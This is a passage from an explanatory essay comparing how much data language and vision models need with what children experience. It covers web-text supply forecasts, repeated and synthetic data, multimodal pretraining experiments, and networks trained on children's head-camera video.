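| 100,000 a month | 4.8 million | about 4 million |
| 5 million a year | 20 million | 1 million |
| 10 million a year | 40 million | 500,000 |
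| 30,000 a day | 44 million | about 460,000 |
| 1 million a month | 48 million | about 420,000 |

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million by adulthood. The model receives 100,000 times as much data as even an adult has.

This ratio is relevant to whether machines learn as much as people from as little experience, but it measures only exposure to language. A child who hears "cup" is often also looking at one or drinking from it. Patel tries to include sensory input and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. That is still far fewer than 25 trillion, although the estimate also depends on how one converts sights into tokens.

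Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel uses the Chinchilla equation to argue that size alone can't close the data gap between models and people. With infinitely many parameters, the penalty for limited size would vanish, so the penalty for limited data could grow by the same amount without raising the loss. For Chinchilla itself, the corrected constants give penalties of about 0.081 for size and 0.075 for data. The data penalty could therefore roughly double, which would cut the text needed by a factor of about seven. Patel, using the original constants, gets a factor of about ten. Both are far below the 100,000-fold gap. The calculation assumes the present training method, so a better algorithm could still close the gap.

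Frank's study offers a clue about where children's advantage comes from. He analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, a child makes some progress towards learning a word each time she hears it, and she learns it when her total progress reaches a threshold. If she made the same progress each time, the odds that she says a given word would rise in proportion to her age. In Frank's data, they rose as her age to the power of at least 10.6. Between 20 and 24 months, the odds therefore become about seven times higher, compared with 1.2 times if she made equal progress each time.

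An older child gets more out of each word she hears. In Frank's example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler repeats "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. He found no such acceleration in language models, even ones trained on speech to children. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on what individual children heard. Children's learning may accelerate because their brains mature, or because they use the language they know to learn more. Parents' reports also mix vocabulary with general progress in speaking, and Frank notes that a statistical fit cannot settle the cause.

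Inefficient training need not trouble a company that wants to sell a working system because, as Patel says, a developer pays for the training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses. A larger worry is whether there will be enough text.

### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of text on the indexed web in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and revised their figures in 2024. They started from Google's index, which has about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they arrived at a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

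Much of this is junk or near-duplicate text. They judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much harm to performance. Of the central estimate, that is roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens, well above the 20 to 30 trillion that LeCun describes as nearly all public text. His figure is closer to what developers were already using. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens.

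Developers can also use the same text more than once. In June 2024, Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of text, including useful repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. It expected a single training run to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Epoch still listed these figures on its page in 2026.

The forecast assumes that developers choose the model size and amount of text that give the best result for their compute. Many instead train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Moderate use of this approach would bring the date forward to 2027, and extreme use to 2025. The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate they would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to 86 trillion by 2026. Outsiders can't easily check how close developers have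 come, because the makers of some of the largest models, including GPT-4, have not disclosed how much text they used.

Epoch has pushed its forecast back before. In 2022 it predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of usable existing text about fivefold. They also found that text kept much of its value when repeated in training, which raised the estimate another two to five times.

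Other sources of human text would do little to delay the shortage. Private messages and closed social media might delay it by about a year and a half, according to Villalobos and colleagues, but using them would violate their writers' privacy. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Video on the public web comes to about 1,350 trillion tokens if each second counts as 30 tokens, as Epoch assumes. Villalobos and colleagues consider this too little to prevent a bottleneck. Video looks almost unlimited when measured in bytes. LeCun has said that YouTube users upload as many bytes every half hour as all public text contains.

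Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep enlarging the model while the text stayed fixed, and Epoch estimates that the gains from this could match those from up to a hundredfold increase in ordinary training compute before levelling off. Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Amodei estimated a 10 per cent chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

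### What a second reading is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on the same text more than once, a case the Chinchilla equation leaves out. They treated repeated text as a smaller amount of new text, and each extra pass added less than the one before. For example, if each pass added 90 per cent as much as the previous one, four passes would be equivalent to one pass over about 3.4 times as much new text, and even an infinite number would be equivalent to only ten times as much.

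Villalobos and colleagues report that the measured limit on the benefit of repeating text was equivalent to having between 3 and 15 times the original text. They used at most five times in their forecast, because getting near the upper end takes a wasteful number of passes. They also report that repetition could make up for losing as much as 75 per cent of the text. A developer with a quarter of the text she wants can get much of the benefit of the full amount by training on it four times, but repetition can't make up the shortfall if she has only a hundredth.

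Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, explain the loss of value differently. Their law separates D, the number of different examples, from T, the number the model sees in total, counting repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

N and E mean the same as in the Chinchilla equation. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. The quantity h adds up the effects of three problems: a model that is too small, one that has trained too briefly, and one that has overfitted, meaning it has learned patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to the results.

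More passes over the same text raise T, which shrinks the penalty for brief training. They don't change the overfitting term, which depends only on the model's size and the number of different examples, and which grows as the model gets larger. For any fixed collection of text, increasing the model's size beyond some point therefore gives a worse result, even with unlimited compute. If this is right, Patel's infinitely large model overstates what scaling can achieve, and compute cannot fully replace new data.

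Bryant and Liu fitted several laws to some training runs and used them to predict runs with more compute or data. Their law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons. But their own experiments were small, and one of the two failures was in predicting the higher-compute runs of a language model trained on simple stories. They also used five published sets of language-model results, of which only the one from Muennighoff and colleagues included repeated text. There is good evidence that repetition has a limit, but the exact limit for a very large model is uncertain.

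### Text written by models

Language models can produce text in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But Stanford HAI (2026) concluded in its AI Index report that synthetic (model-generated) data was still not replacing real data in pretraining.

One reason is that a model seldom produces some kinds of text, so a successor trained on its output sees too little of them. If people describe a local festival in a thousand ways and the model learns only the fifty most common, its successor will see only those fifty and may learn fewer still. Over several generations, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues report that more varied data, or a mixture of human and synthetic text, can reduce the damage.

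Synthetic data work much better where a computer can check them. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for solving geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. A model that writes a thousand attempted proofs may get only ten right, but a checker can pick out those ten, which may include steps no person had written down. The new information comes from the checking. If a model writes a thousand recipes, somebody has to cook them to find out which ones taste good.

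Synthetic text can therefore replace much of the human text that a model would need for practice in mathematics and programming. It can also restate facts that are rare in the original data, giving the model more chances to learn them. It is a poor replacement for reports of things that neither the model nor its checker can find out. For general text, selecting data carefully may help more than generating it. For example, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, after its developers removed duplicates and chose the training data more carefully.

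## Training experiments that change the mix of data types

Researchers can find out whether a model needs pictures by training two otherwise identical models, one with pictures and one without, and giving both the same tests. Totals of words and bytes cannot settle this, because they do not show what a model would have learned without pictures.

### Why the models must start from scratch

Most systems that accept pictures began as language models. Their developers connected a trained language model to an encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and then continued training on captioned images. Suppose such a system is given a photo of a kitchen and correctly answers that the stockpot won't fit on the low shelf. It may have learned about pots and shelves from the images or from the large amount of text it was trained on first, and nobody can tell which by testing the finished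 system.

Native multimodal pretraining removes this problem by training one network on several modalities from the start. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, used it to compare mixtures of text, video, captioned images and recordings of movement. Their standard model had 2.3 billion parameters and used 1.5 billion of them for each token. It learned text by predicting the next token, and images by removing random noise added to them during training.

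The new network was trained from scratch, but it received pictures through SigLIP 2, an encoder that had already learned from captioned images. The team also trained a version on raw pixels. It predicted text slightly better than any version with an encoder and was only slightly less accurate on questions about images, so the encoder probably doesn't explain the main results.

These experiments test different things depending on what researchers hold fixed. If both models read the same amount of text and one also gets images, the experiment shows whether images add anything to that text, but the model with images also gets more training. If the total number of tokens stays the same, images replace some of the text, and the experiment shows which mixture works better for that number of tokens.

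### Adding video and captions to 520 billion tokens of text

For their largest comparison of mixtures, Tong and colleagues held the text fixed. The baseline model read 520 billion tokens of web text and nothing else. Three other models read the same amount of text and received another 520 billion tokens of other data:

- video without captions
- captioned images from the web
- video, captioned images and recordings labelled with actions

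On web text that none of the models had seen, the model trained with video predicted slightly better than the text-only baseline. The model trained with captioned images did worst, and the one trained on all the data types did slightly worse than the baseline. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, all three models trained on mixed data did slightly worse than the baseline.

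The model sampled one frame of video a second and turned each frame into 256 tokens, so 520 billion tokens come to about 560,000 hours. That is 35 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake, although the frames were small stills and may have included repeats. If seeing the world greatly helped a model predict what people write about it, that much video should have lowered the loss on text more than slightly.

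This small benefit may not be reliable. In a separate comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, a model trained on text and images had a loss of 2.59 on web text, against 2.61 for a text-only model. With a different network design, the text-only model had the lower loss, at 2.48 against 2.51. Average loss can hide a gain in a particular skill, as it does for rare chains of deduction, so these results do not rule out narrower benefits.

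The harm from captioned images seems to come from the captions. A caption such as "blue ceramic mug, white background" is unlike most web prose, and learning to write captions moves a model away from ordinary text. Tong and colleagues measured how much three sets of captions differed from their web text. Captions that a model had rewritten to be more informative differed the most, and they harmed text prediction more than the original web captions did. Raw video, which has no captions, did not harm text prediction.

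The model still needed captioned images to answer questions about pictures and to generate pictures from a description, probably because only paired data link words to what they refer to. The mixture that included every data type gave the best answers to questions about images, so even a developer who cares only about that skill has reason to train on more than captioned images.

### General data against more practice

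Tong and colleagues tested how the mix of training data affects visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question such as "How many chairs are at the table?" One model trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions. Others trained on only 20 billion, plus 80 billion tokens of web text, captioned images or video. All of these mixed models scored higher than the model trained only on questions.

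The result is surprising for web text, which contains no pictures. A likely explanation is that many visual questions are hard because of the knowledge or reasoning they require, rather than because the images are hard to interpret. A question about a food-chain diagram, for example, requires some biology. Repetition may also have played a part. If the specialist was trained on the same questions many times, the repeats would have brought diminishing returns, and almost any fresh data might have looked good by comparison.

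The second test was navigation. The model received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, with numbers for the distance and the turn, and had to predict what the camera would see next. To plan a route, a program generated 120 possible sequences of movements, used the model to predict where each would lead, and averaged the five whose predicted final view looked most like a photo of the goal. The error was the distance between the planned route and the correct one.

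Doubling the navigation data from 50 to 100 billion tokens reduced the error somewhat. Adding 50 billion tokens of general data instead reduced it more, and plain video reduced it most. Another experiment kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data between 0.1 and 25 per cent. Performance was close to its best at 1 per cent, or 2 billion tokens.

Tong and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict the results of a movement comes mostly from general training. However, the other 99 per cent of the training data included video clips for which a model had written a description of the action that led from one moment to the next, so the network had already practised a similar task, predicting a later scene from an earlier one and an action in words. The test also covered only two seconds of movement at a time. It is good evidence that a model can transfer what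 it learned from varied video to a particular robot's camera, but it provides little evidence about handling objects.

### Why vision needs more data

In the same experiments, Tong and colleagues measured how the best balance between model size and data differs between text and images. They trained models of many sizes at several levels of compute and found the best size at each level. The best number of parameters grew in proportion to C^a and the best number of tokens in proportion to C^b, where C is compute and a and b add up to 1.

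| | a (model size) | b (data) | Growth in model size with 100 times the compute | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, standard network | 0.47 | 0.53 | 8.7 times | 11 times |
| Vision, standard network | 0.37 | 0.63 | 5.5 times | 18 times |
| Language, mixture of experts | 0.41 | 0.59 | 6.6 times | 15 times |
| Vision, mixture of experts | 0.36 | 0.64 | 5.2 times | 19 times |

The figures for language in a standard network are close to the Chinchilla advice to increase model size and data equally. Vision needs more data and a smaller model than language does. In the Chinchilla equation, this means the penalty for limited images shrinks more slowly than the penalty for limited model size. A plausible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that pictures and video are redundant. Text packs more separate facts into the same number of tokens, and a model needs more parameters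 to store them.

This becomes a practical problem in large models, because a single network can't have a different size for each type of data. As a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the ideal ratio of visual data to text increases by a factor of 14. If it grows to a trillion parameters, the factor is 51. A developer would have to give the model too few images or far more text than it needs.

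A mixture-of-experts network eases the conflict. It has many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can store a great deal without using all its parameters for each token. By the same arithmetic, the factors fall to about 5 and 10. Tong and colleagues found that many more experts in such a network specialised in text than in images, although the training program encouraged equal use of all of them.

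These exponents describe a network that learns to produce images. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models that only had to predict the text around an image. They found similar data exponents for plain text (about 0.35) and text with images (0.31 to 0.38, depending on the mixture). Vision therefore seems to need so much data when a model must predict in detail what things look like. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every detail of a scene is a wasteful way to learn from it, and gives less support to the idea that understanding pictures always takes more data than understanding text.

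### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

In another set of runs, Tong and colleagues trained models on mixes of text and captioned images, using 0 to 100 billion tokens of each. Adding text improved the generated pictures at every amount of image data, but adding images barely changed text prediction at any amount of text. The team suggests that text helps because the tests ask for pictures based on written descriptions, and a model that understands a description better draws a more accurate picture.

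That can't be the whole explanation, because Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, also found a benefit for pictures generated without any description. They kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and every visual score rose. The largest relative gains were on questions that need outside knowledge and on questions about charts and printed words, where language is clearly useful. But scores on questions about depth, counting and position also rose, and the model's loss on images with no text attached fell.

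One possible explanation is that text and images reflect the same world, so structure a network learns from one is useful for the other. Another is that longer training on varied data improves processing that the network uses for all types of data, since the run with the most text was five times as long as the run with none. A control that added the same number of tokens from an unrelated sequence would help to distinguish between these explanations.

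Transfer in the other direction was weak. When Han and colleagues fixed the text at 50 billion tokens and added image-understanding data, language scores fell slightly. Like Tong and colleagues, they attribute the drop to the wording of captions. Learning to generate images had a roughly neutral effect.

Wu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated web pages. Average scores on 16 language tests stayed about the same. With the largest share of image data, matching the loss of a text-only model took an estimated 16.9 per cent more compute. The extra data itself increased compute by 30 per cent, so the image data partly substituted for text. With the smallest share, the corresponding figures were 4.7 per cent and 10 per cent.

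But image data contain words as well as pictures, and this comparison doesn't separate them. To separate them, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of models on the same text, including captions, in the same order. One model in each pair also received the pictures, while the other received a meaningless blank token in place of each piece of a picture. Neither used a pretrained encoder, and the models ranged from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (the ones a network uses for a single token).

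Removing the pictures hardly changed the loss on plain text. Across all sizes and budgets, the difference stayed within about 0.13 per cent in either direction and averaged almost exactly zero. The two studies used the same amounts of text and image data and very similar models, so the saving in the earlier one probably came from the captions and the writing around the pictures rather than the pictures.

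The images did help the models predict captions. Without them, the loss on text that accompanied an image was about 3.4 per cent higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1 per cent higher at the largest. Some benefit is unsurprising, since a photo of a dog makes the word "dog" easier to predict. The steady growth of the gap, by roughly a fifth for each doubling of compute, is more informative because it shows that larger and longer-trained models made more use of the images.

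On 15 general language tests, the largest model scored 46.3 per cent when trained with pictures and 45.8 without. Training with pictures improved its scores in coding, general understanding and common sense, but lowered its logic score from 45.0 to 40.8. These differences are weak evidence that pictures help or hurt. The logic scores were 43.7 with pictures and 44.4 without one checkpoint earlier, and the lead was reversed on one of the two coding tests. Each model was also trained only once, and different random starting values might have changed the order.

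### Joining text and images early or late

Developers who want to train a model on both text and images have to decide when to combine them. In late fusion they train on text first and add images later, and in early fusion they mix the two from the beginning. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compared the two with a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens of text and captioned images. The amount of each type of data was the same for every model, and only the timing changed. Models that started on images later therefore had a higher proportion of images in the rest of their training.

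The table gives results for the model with 1 billion parameters. The last column is accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

| When images start | Share of image data from then on | Loss on captions | Loss on text | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 45% | 0.966 | 3.03 | 48.6% |
| Late in the run | 78% | 0.903 | 3.16 | 45.7% |
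| After all the text | 100% | 0.871 | 5.85 | 31.4% |

Training on all the text first and then only on captioned images nearly destroyed the model's language ability. The probability it typically assigned to the correct token in ordinary text fell from about 5 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Few developers would choose such an extreme schedule, since mixing some text into the second stage prevents the collapse. The middle row is a fairer example of late fusion, and the decline in language ability there is modest.

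Late fusion improved caption prediction, but the gain did not carry over to tests of vision, where the schedules ranked inconsistently on three sets of questions about images and documents. As models grew from 300 million to 1 billion parameters, the gap in caption prediction between the earliest and latest schedules shrank by 40 per cent, while late fusion's harm to text performance stayed nearly constant. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend early fusion for large models, though they fitted their law to models with at most 3.5 billion parameters.

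Han and colleagues also favour training on images and text together from an early stage. They report that when images are added late, training improves the network's visual parts less and the network relies on what it has already learned from language, an effect they call "vision laziness". Such a model might answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a green banana in a photo. If the effect holds in large systems, a poor result from a language model with vision added afterwards is weak evidence about what images can contribute, because the model may have made little use of them.

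Fewer of the older studies are about timing than their titles suggest. According to Liew and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor and colleagues, 2025) mainly compared models that have a pretrained visual encoder with models that have none and mix all their data from the start. Wu and colleagues trained no late-fusion models for comparison, so their results do not show that starting early is better either.

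### Different kinds of text

Liew and colleagues also estimated how much of one kind of data is equivalent to a given amount of another. They trained models on text and then on either captioned images or illustrated web pages, and fitted this exchange rate to the losses.

For predicting ordinary text, a token from an illustrated web page was worth about 0.77 of a token of plain text, and a token from a captioned image about 0.44. For predicting captions, a token of plain text was worth only 0.013 of a token of caption data, so replacing one caption token would take about 77 tokens of text. But for predicting the writing in illustrated web pages, a token of plain text was worth slightly more than a token from those pages.

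Illustrated pages and captioned images both combine words with pictures, so the large difference between them most likely comes from the kind of writing, not from modality. An illustrated article has sentences that follow from one another, while a caption is often a fragment. This fits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that models with the same overall loss can have different abilities if they were trained on different collections of web text.

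The exchange rate for captions is compatible with the finding that language greatly helps vision, because the two studies measured different things. Han and colleagues gave their models a short final stage of training on visual questions, then tested their answers, which depend on knowledge and reasoning as well as sight. Liew and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the short descriptions people attach to web images. A model can learn a good deal from a novel about why people carry umbrellas, which could help it answer a visual question, but it learns almost nothing about how an online shop would describe an umbrella.

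Computer code differs from prose in structure more than captions do. A program may define a quantity on one line and use it 200 lines later, and a single wrong symbol can make the whole program fail. Predicting code may therefore train a model to keep track of details over long distances, which could help it reason in prose. To test the effect of structure more directly, researchers could train a model first on artificial sequences, such as long strings of correctly nested brackets, and then on language. Brackets contain no facts about the world, so if the model then needed less prose to reach the same performance, the benefit would have to come from how it had learned to process sequences.

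Answering both questions requires experiments that vary the text. The studies by Tong and colleagues and by Liew and colleagues, and both studies by Wu's team, used the same source of plain text throughout, so their results cannot show whether code or artificial sequences could replace some of what images add.

### What a text-only model loses

A model that has never received an image needs further training before it can answer questions about one. Tong and colleagues therefore trained their text-only baseline on the same visual questions they gave the multimodal models. It learned to answer many of them, but the models whose pretraining had included images and video throughout still scored higher with every encoder the team tried.

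Tests given entirely in words are more relevant to the claim that text is enough. Wu and colleagues used two from SpatialEval, in which a model reads a description of a maze or a map and answers questions about it. Training on image data improved scores only a little for models with 71 million or 128 million parameters. It helped larger models more, and the gain was largest at 3 billion parameters.

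*More Than Seeing* covered 15 such tests, in six groups. The table compares the largest pair of models at the end of training. It also shows the average lead over 13 checkpoints, which is less affected by chance variation at any single checkpoint.

| Skill, tested in words only | With pictures | With blanks | Average lead during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions of objects | 44.0% | 41.2% | under 1 point |
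| Finding and counting objects in a described scene | 40.0% | 33.5% | 2.9 points |
| Following routes | 44.6% | 42.0% | 3.0 points |
| Geometry | 48.1% | 44.0% | under 1 point |
| Everyday physical problems | 61.2% | 57.5% | under 1 point |
| Planning how to stack blocks | 27.6% | 21.0% | 5.2 points |
| All six groups | 44.3% | 39.9% | 1.9 points |

The final checkpoint overstates the benefit of adding pictures. The lead averaged under 2 points over the whole run, and there was no lead after 200 billion tokens. Gains lasted in three groups of problems, all of which involve keeping track of an arrangement as it changes or as the description gets longer. Physical problems, such as choosing the right tool for a household job, showed almost no lasting benefit, perhaps because written text already contains so much practical advice.

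Block stacking illustrates the gain. The model reads which blocks are on the table and must list the moves needed to build a given tower, without picking up a block that has another on top. In one problem with ten blocks, the model trained with pictures gave all 18 correct actions, and it succeeded on each of four attempts. The model trained with blanks gave three legal moves and stopped. Across all the problems, the model trained with blanks more often stopped short of the goal, while the model trained with pictures more often tried to pick up a covered block. Training with pictures seems to have improved the model's grasp of the target arrangement more than its ability to follow the rules.

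Scale made a much larger difference than pictures did. Without pictures, the average spatial score rose from 15.1 per cent in the smallest model to 39.9 per cent in the largest. The largest model with blanks also solved 13 per cent of the problems with five or more blocks, against 16.6 per cent for the largest model with pictures. Models trained with pictures solved none of these longer problems at 590 million parameters or fewer. Because scores kept improving with text alone, this is evidence against the absolute version of the claim about data type, at least for spatial skills that can be tested in words. The results fit the practical version better, since models scored somewhat higher when the same amount of text came with pictures.

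These results might not hold at the size of current systems. Han and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with models of 13.5 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, but most of the evidence comes from models with 3 billion active parameters or fewer. Training on each 520-billion-token mixture took about 10²² FLOP, which is roughly a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP that recent growth rates imply for the largest training runs of 2026.

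The trends with model size do not settle whether images would help larger models more or less. In the July study by Wu's team, image data helped more with written mazes and maps as models grew. In *More Than Seeing*, the lead on spatial tests was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters, zero at 340 million, about 1.2 points at the next two sizes and 4.4 points at 3 billion. A larger model might learn more from each picture, or it might learn the same spatial regularities from text, so that pictures add less.

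## Models trained on what a child sees and hears

Researchers have trained networks on recordings from small cameras worn on children's heads, then tested what the networks could do. This allows a fairer comparison with children than training on web pages and captioned photographs, which aren't how children usually learn about the world.

If a network trained this way matches people at some skill, the skill requires neither trillions of words nor much inborn knowledge. A network that falls short is harder to interpret, because its learning method may be worse than a child's, and a child may be born with some of what the network has to learn. The recordings also leave out touch, balance and the child's choices about what to look at and pick up.

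### The recordings

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings from infants who wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. According to *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, the three children all came from English-speaking families, and each had a psychologist as main caregiver. The reported hours of video vary with how researchers prepare it. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) gives about 500 hours, 221 of them from a boy known as S, while later work uses 472 hours, with 194 from S.

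BabyView is a newer and larger collection, with 868 hours from 34 children in its 2025 release. Its cameras record clearer sound than earlier ones and capture more of the scene above and below the centre. The taller view makes the picture more likely to include whatever people are talking about, as *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) points out.

Both collections cover very little of a childhood. The 194 hours from S are about 1 per cent of the time LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. BabyView totals roughly three months of waking life, but averages only 26 hours per child. A network trained on these recordings therefore gets far less visual input than a preschooler, and researchers have had to estimate what it would learn from more data.

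### Orhan's two estimates

In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) asked how much video a network would need to train on to recognise objects as well as people do. He combined SAYCam with films and head-camera video from adults, and trained networks on the resulting 1,301 hours without labels. One method trained networks to identify which five-minute stretch of video a frame came from. Another, DINO, trained them to produce the same output for differently altered copies of a frame.

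The test was ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A photo counts as correct if any of the network's five guesses is right. Two trained people had made errors on 5.1 and 12 per cent of the photos, so Orhan took 90 per cent as a cautious figure for human accuracy. A network trained only on video has not learned the names of the categories, so Orhan trained each network further on 13 labelled photos per category, the same number that the people had seen.

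After 1,301 hours of video, both methods scored about 43 per cent. Orhan repeated the training with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the video, plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the hours and extended a straight line to 90 per cent. For the five-minute method, the line rises by roughly 7 points with each tenfold increase in video, so it reaches 90 per cent after nearly seven increases, or about 900,000 years of video. For DINO, the line rises by under 5 points each time and reaches 90 per cent at an estimated 1.4 billion years.

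A difference of 2 or 3 points in slope thus changed the estimate more than a thousandfold. The number of labels also had a large effect. The people who took the test already knew what a dog or a teapot was, while the network had only 13 labelled photos of each, so Orhan also tried about 26 photos. The estimates fell to 6,400 years for the five-minute method and 2.3 million years for DINO, both still far longer than a lifetime.

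Orhan suggested two explanations for such a gap. An empiricist would say that a child receives much more than a stream of video, and a rationalist would say that evolution has given children a head start. His next paper supported a third explanation, that the networks had been too small and the image resolution too low.

Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, trained 78 networks on up to 4,971 hours of video, nearly three-quarters of it from adults. He varied the amount of video, the number of parameters and the resolution of the images. Each network learned by filling in frames with 80 per cent of the picture hidden. He then fitted one formula to all the results:

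accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters, r is the number of pixels in an image, and the other letters are constants. Because the bracketed terms are multiplied together, a large network with sharp images gains more from each extra hour of video than a small network with blurred ones. For the smallest network at the lowest resolution, the new results still imply between 1 million and 100 million years of video, so the two papers agree where they overlap.

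| | Video | Parameters | Image width | Accuracy with 13 labels per category | Accuracy with about 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5,000 hours | 0.6 billion | 476 pixels | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Everything doubled (projected) | 10,000 hours | 1.3 billion | 672 pixels | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Everything quadrupled (projected) | 20,000 hours | 2.5 billion | 952 pixels | 83.5% | 93.6% |

Orhan concluded that 20,000 hours of video would be enough for roughly human accuracy, given a model with 2.5 billion parameters and images 952 pixels wide. By LeCun's estimate of a four-year-old's waking hours, a child would have been awake that long by her fifth birthday. But the projected accuracy exceeds 90 per cent only with the larger number of labels.

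It also depends on extending the curve fourfold in each of the three factors. That is a small extension compared with the 2021 estimates, which assumed millions of times more video than Orhan had. But his formula has no upper limit, and doubling all three factors once more would take the predicted accuracy above 100 per cent. The curve must therefore flatten at some point, perhaps before it reaches the human level.

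On distorted pictures, such as sketches and silhouettes, people averaged 72.3 per cent and Orhan's largest run scored 39.0. He projected a near-human score of 70.6 per cent only by assuming 25 times as much of everything, including 14 years of uninterrupted video. A network that matched human accuracy on clear photographs might therefore still recognise objects less reliably than a person.

*Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (Orhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a network trained on the 194 hours of video from S with one trained on 200 hours of varied YouTube clips. After 10 or 50 labelled examples of each action, the two were about equally good at recognising what people in short videos were doing. A network trained on all 1,330 hours of the YouTube collection did better than both. At this small scale, the amount of video seems to have mattered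 more than its variety.

### The Zero-shot World Model

Orhan's networks had to be trained on labelled photos before they could be tested, but a toddler reaches for a cup without such training. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that uses no labels. A world model predicts how a scene will change, and "zero-shot" means the network performs a task without training on examples of it.

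Suppose a frame of video shows a hand beside a red cup, and a third of a second later the hand has pushed the cup slightly to the left. The network receives the whole first frame and a random 10 per cent of the second, about 102 of its 1,024 square patches, and predicts the rest. These patches are too sparse to show what the cup looks like, so the network has to take the cup's appearance from the first frame. It learns to use the patches as evidence of movement because they show where things have gone. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixels.

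The researchers get answers from the trained network by making one small change to its input and comparing its predictions before and after.

- To follow a point, they put a white dot on it in the first frame. The place where the two predictions of the second frame differ most is where the point has gone.
- To judge depth, they do the same with a pair of images taken side by side, like the views from two eyes. A nearby point shifts more between the views than a distant one.
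- To find the outline of an object, they move one patch of it to a new position and keep the corners of the picture still, so that the network doesn't treat the change as a movement of the camera. The network predicts that the rest of the object moves too, and the pixels that move together make up the object.
- To predict a short physical event, they reveal where a hand has moved to, along with some unchanged background, and let the network fill in what happened to the things it touched.

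The table shows results for the version with 1 billion parameters. The motion score is the share of points that the network placed within a set distance of their true position, averaged over five such distances. The object score is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines.

| Test | Trained on BabyView (868 hours) | Trained on varied video (about 7,000 hours) | Best label-trained system given the same images |
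|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 65.0% | 74.0% | 62.5% |
| Depth | 89.3% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Objects | 50.0% | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| Short physical events | 95% | 100% | none |

These are strong results for a network trained on about three months of children's waking life. Its lead on motion is partly due to the rules, which limit models to two frames. A tracking system that sees the whole video scores 74.5 per cent. Aw and colleagues also trained the network on 132 hours of recordings from one child, made between the ages of 9 and 30 months, and it did about as well on most of the tests. It still did so when it went through the recordings only once, in the order the child had lived them, apart from some shuffling within periods of a day or less.

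The physical test uses 100 pairs of tabletop images to cover five simple regularities, such as that an object moves as one piece and that pushing one object into another moves the second. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame, so a fairly blurred prediction can pass. Aw and colleagues also checked whether the handled object had moved by about the right amount. The network was right 98 per cent of the time for objects moving as one piece, but 83 or 84 per cent of the time when one object was resting on another.

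#### The same recordings with other methods

Aw and colleagues also trained an existing system, V-JEPA2, on the same BabyView recordings. V-JEPA2 predicts a compressed description of the hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels, which is the kind of prediction LeCun favours. It was right on 96 per cent of the physical events with its usual training data, but on only 37 per cent when trained on BabyView, which is worse than guessing. The Zero-shot World Model lost only 5 percentage points when trained on BabyView instead of varied video. Children's recordings therefore contain enough to learn these regularities, but whether a network learns them depends heavily on the method.

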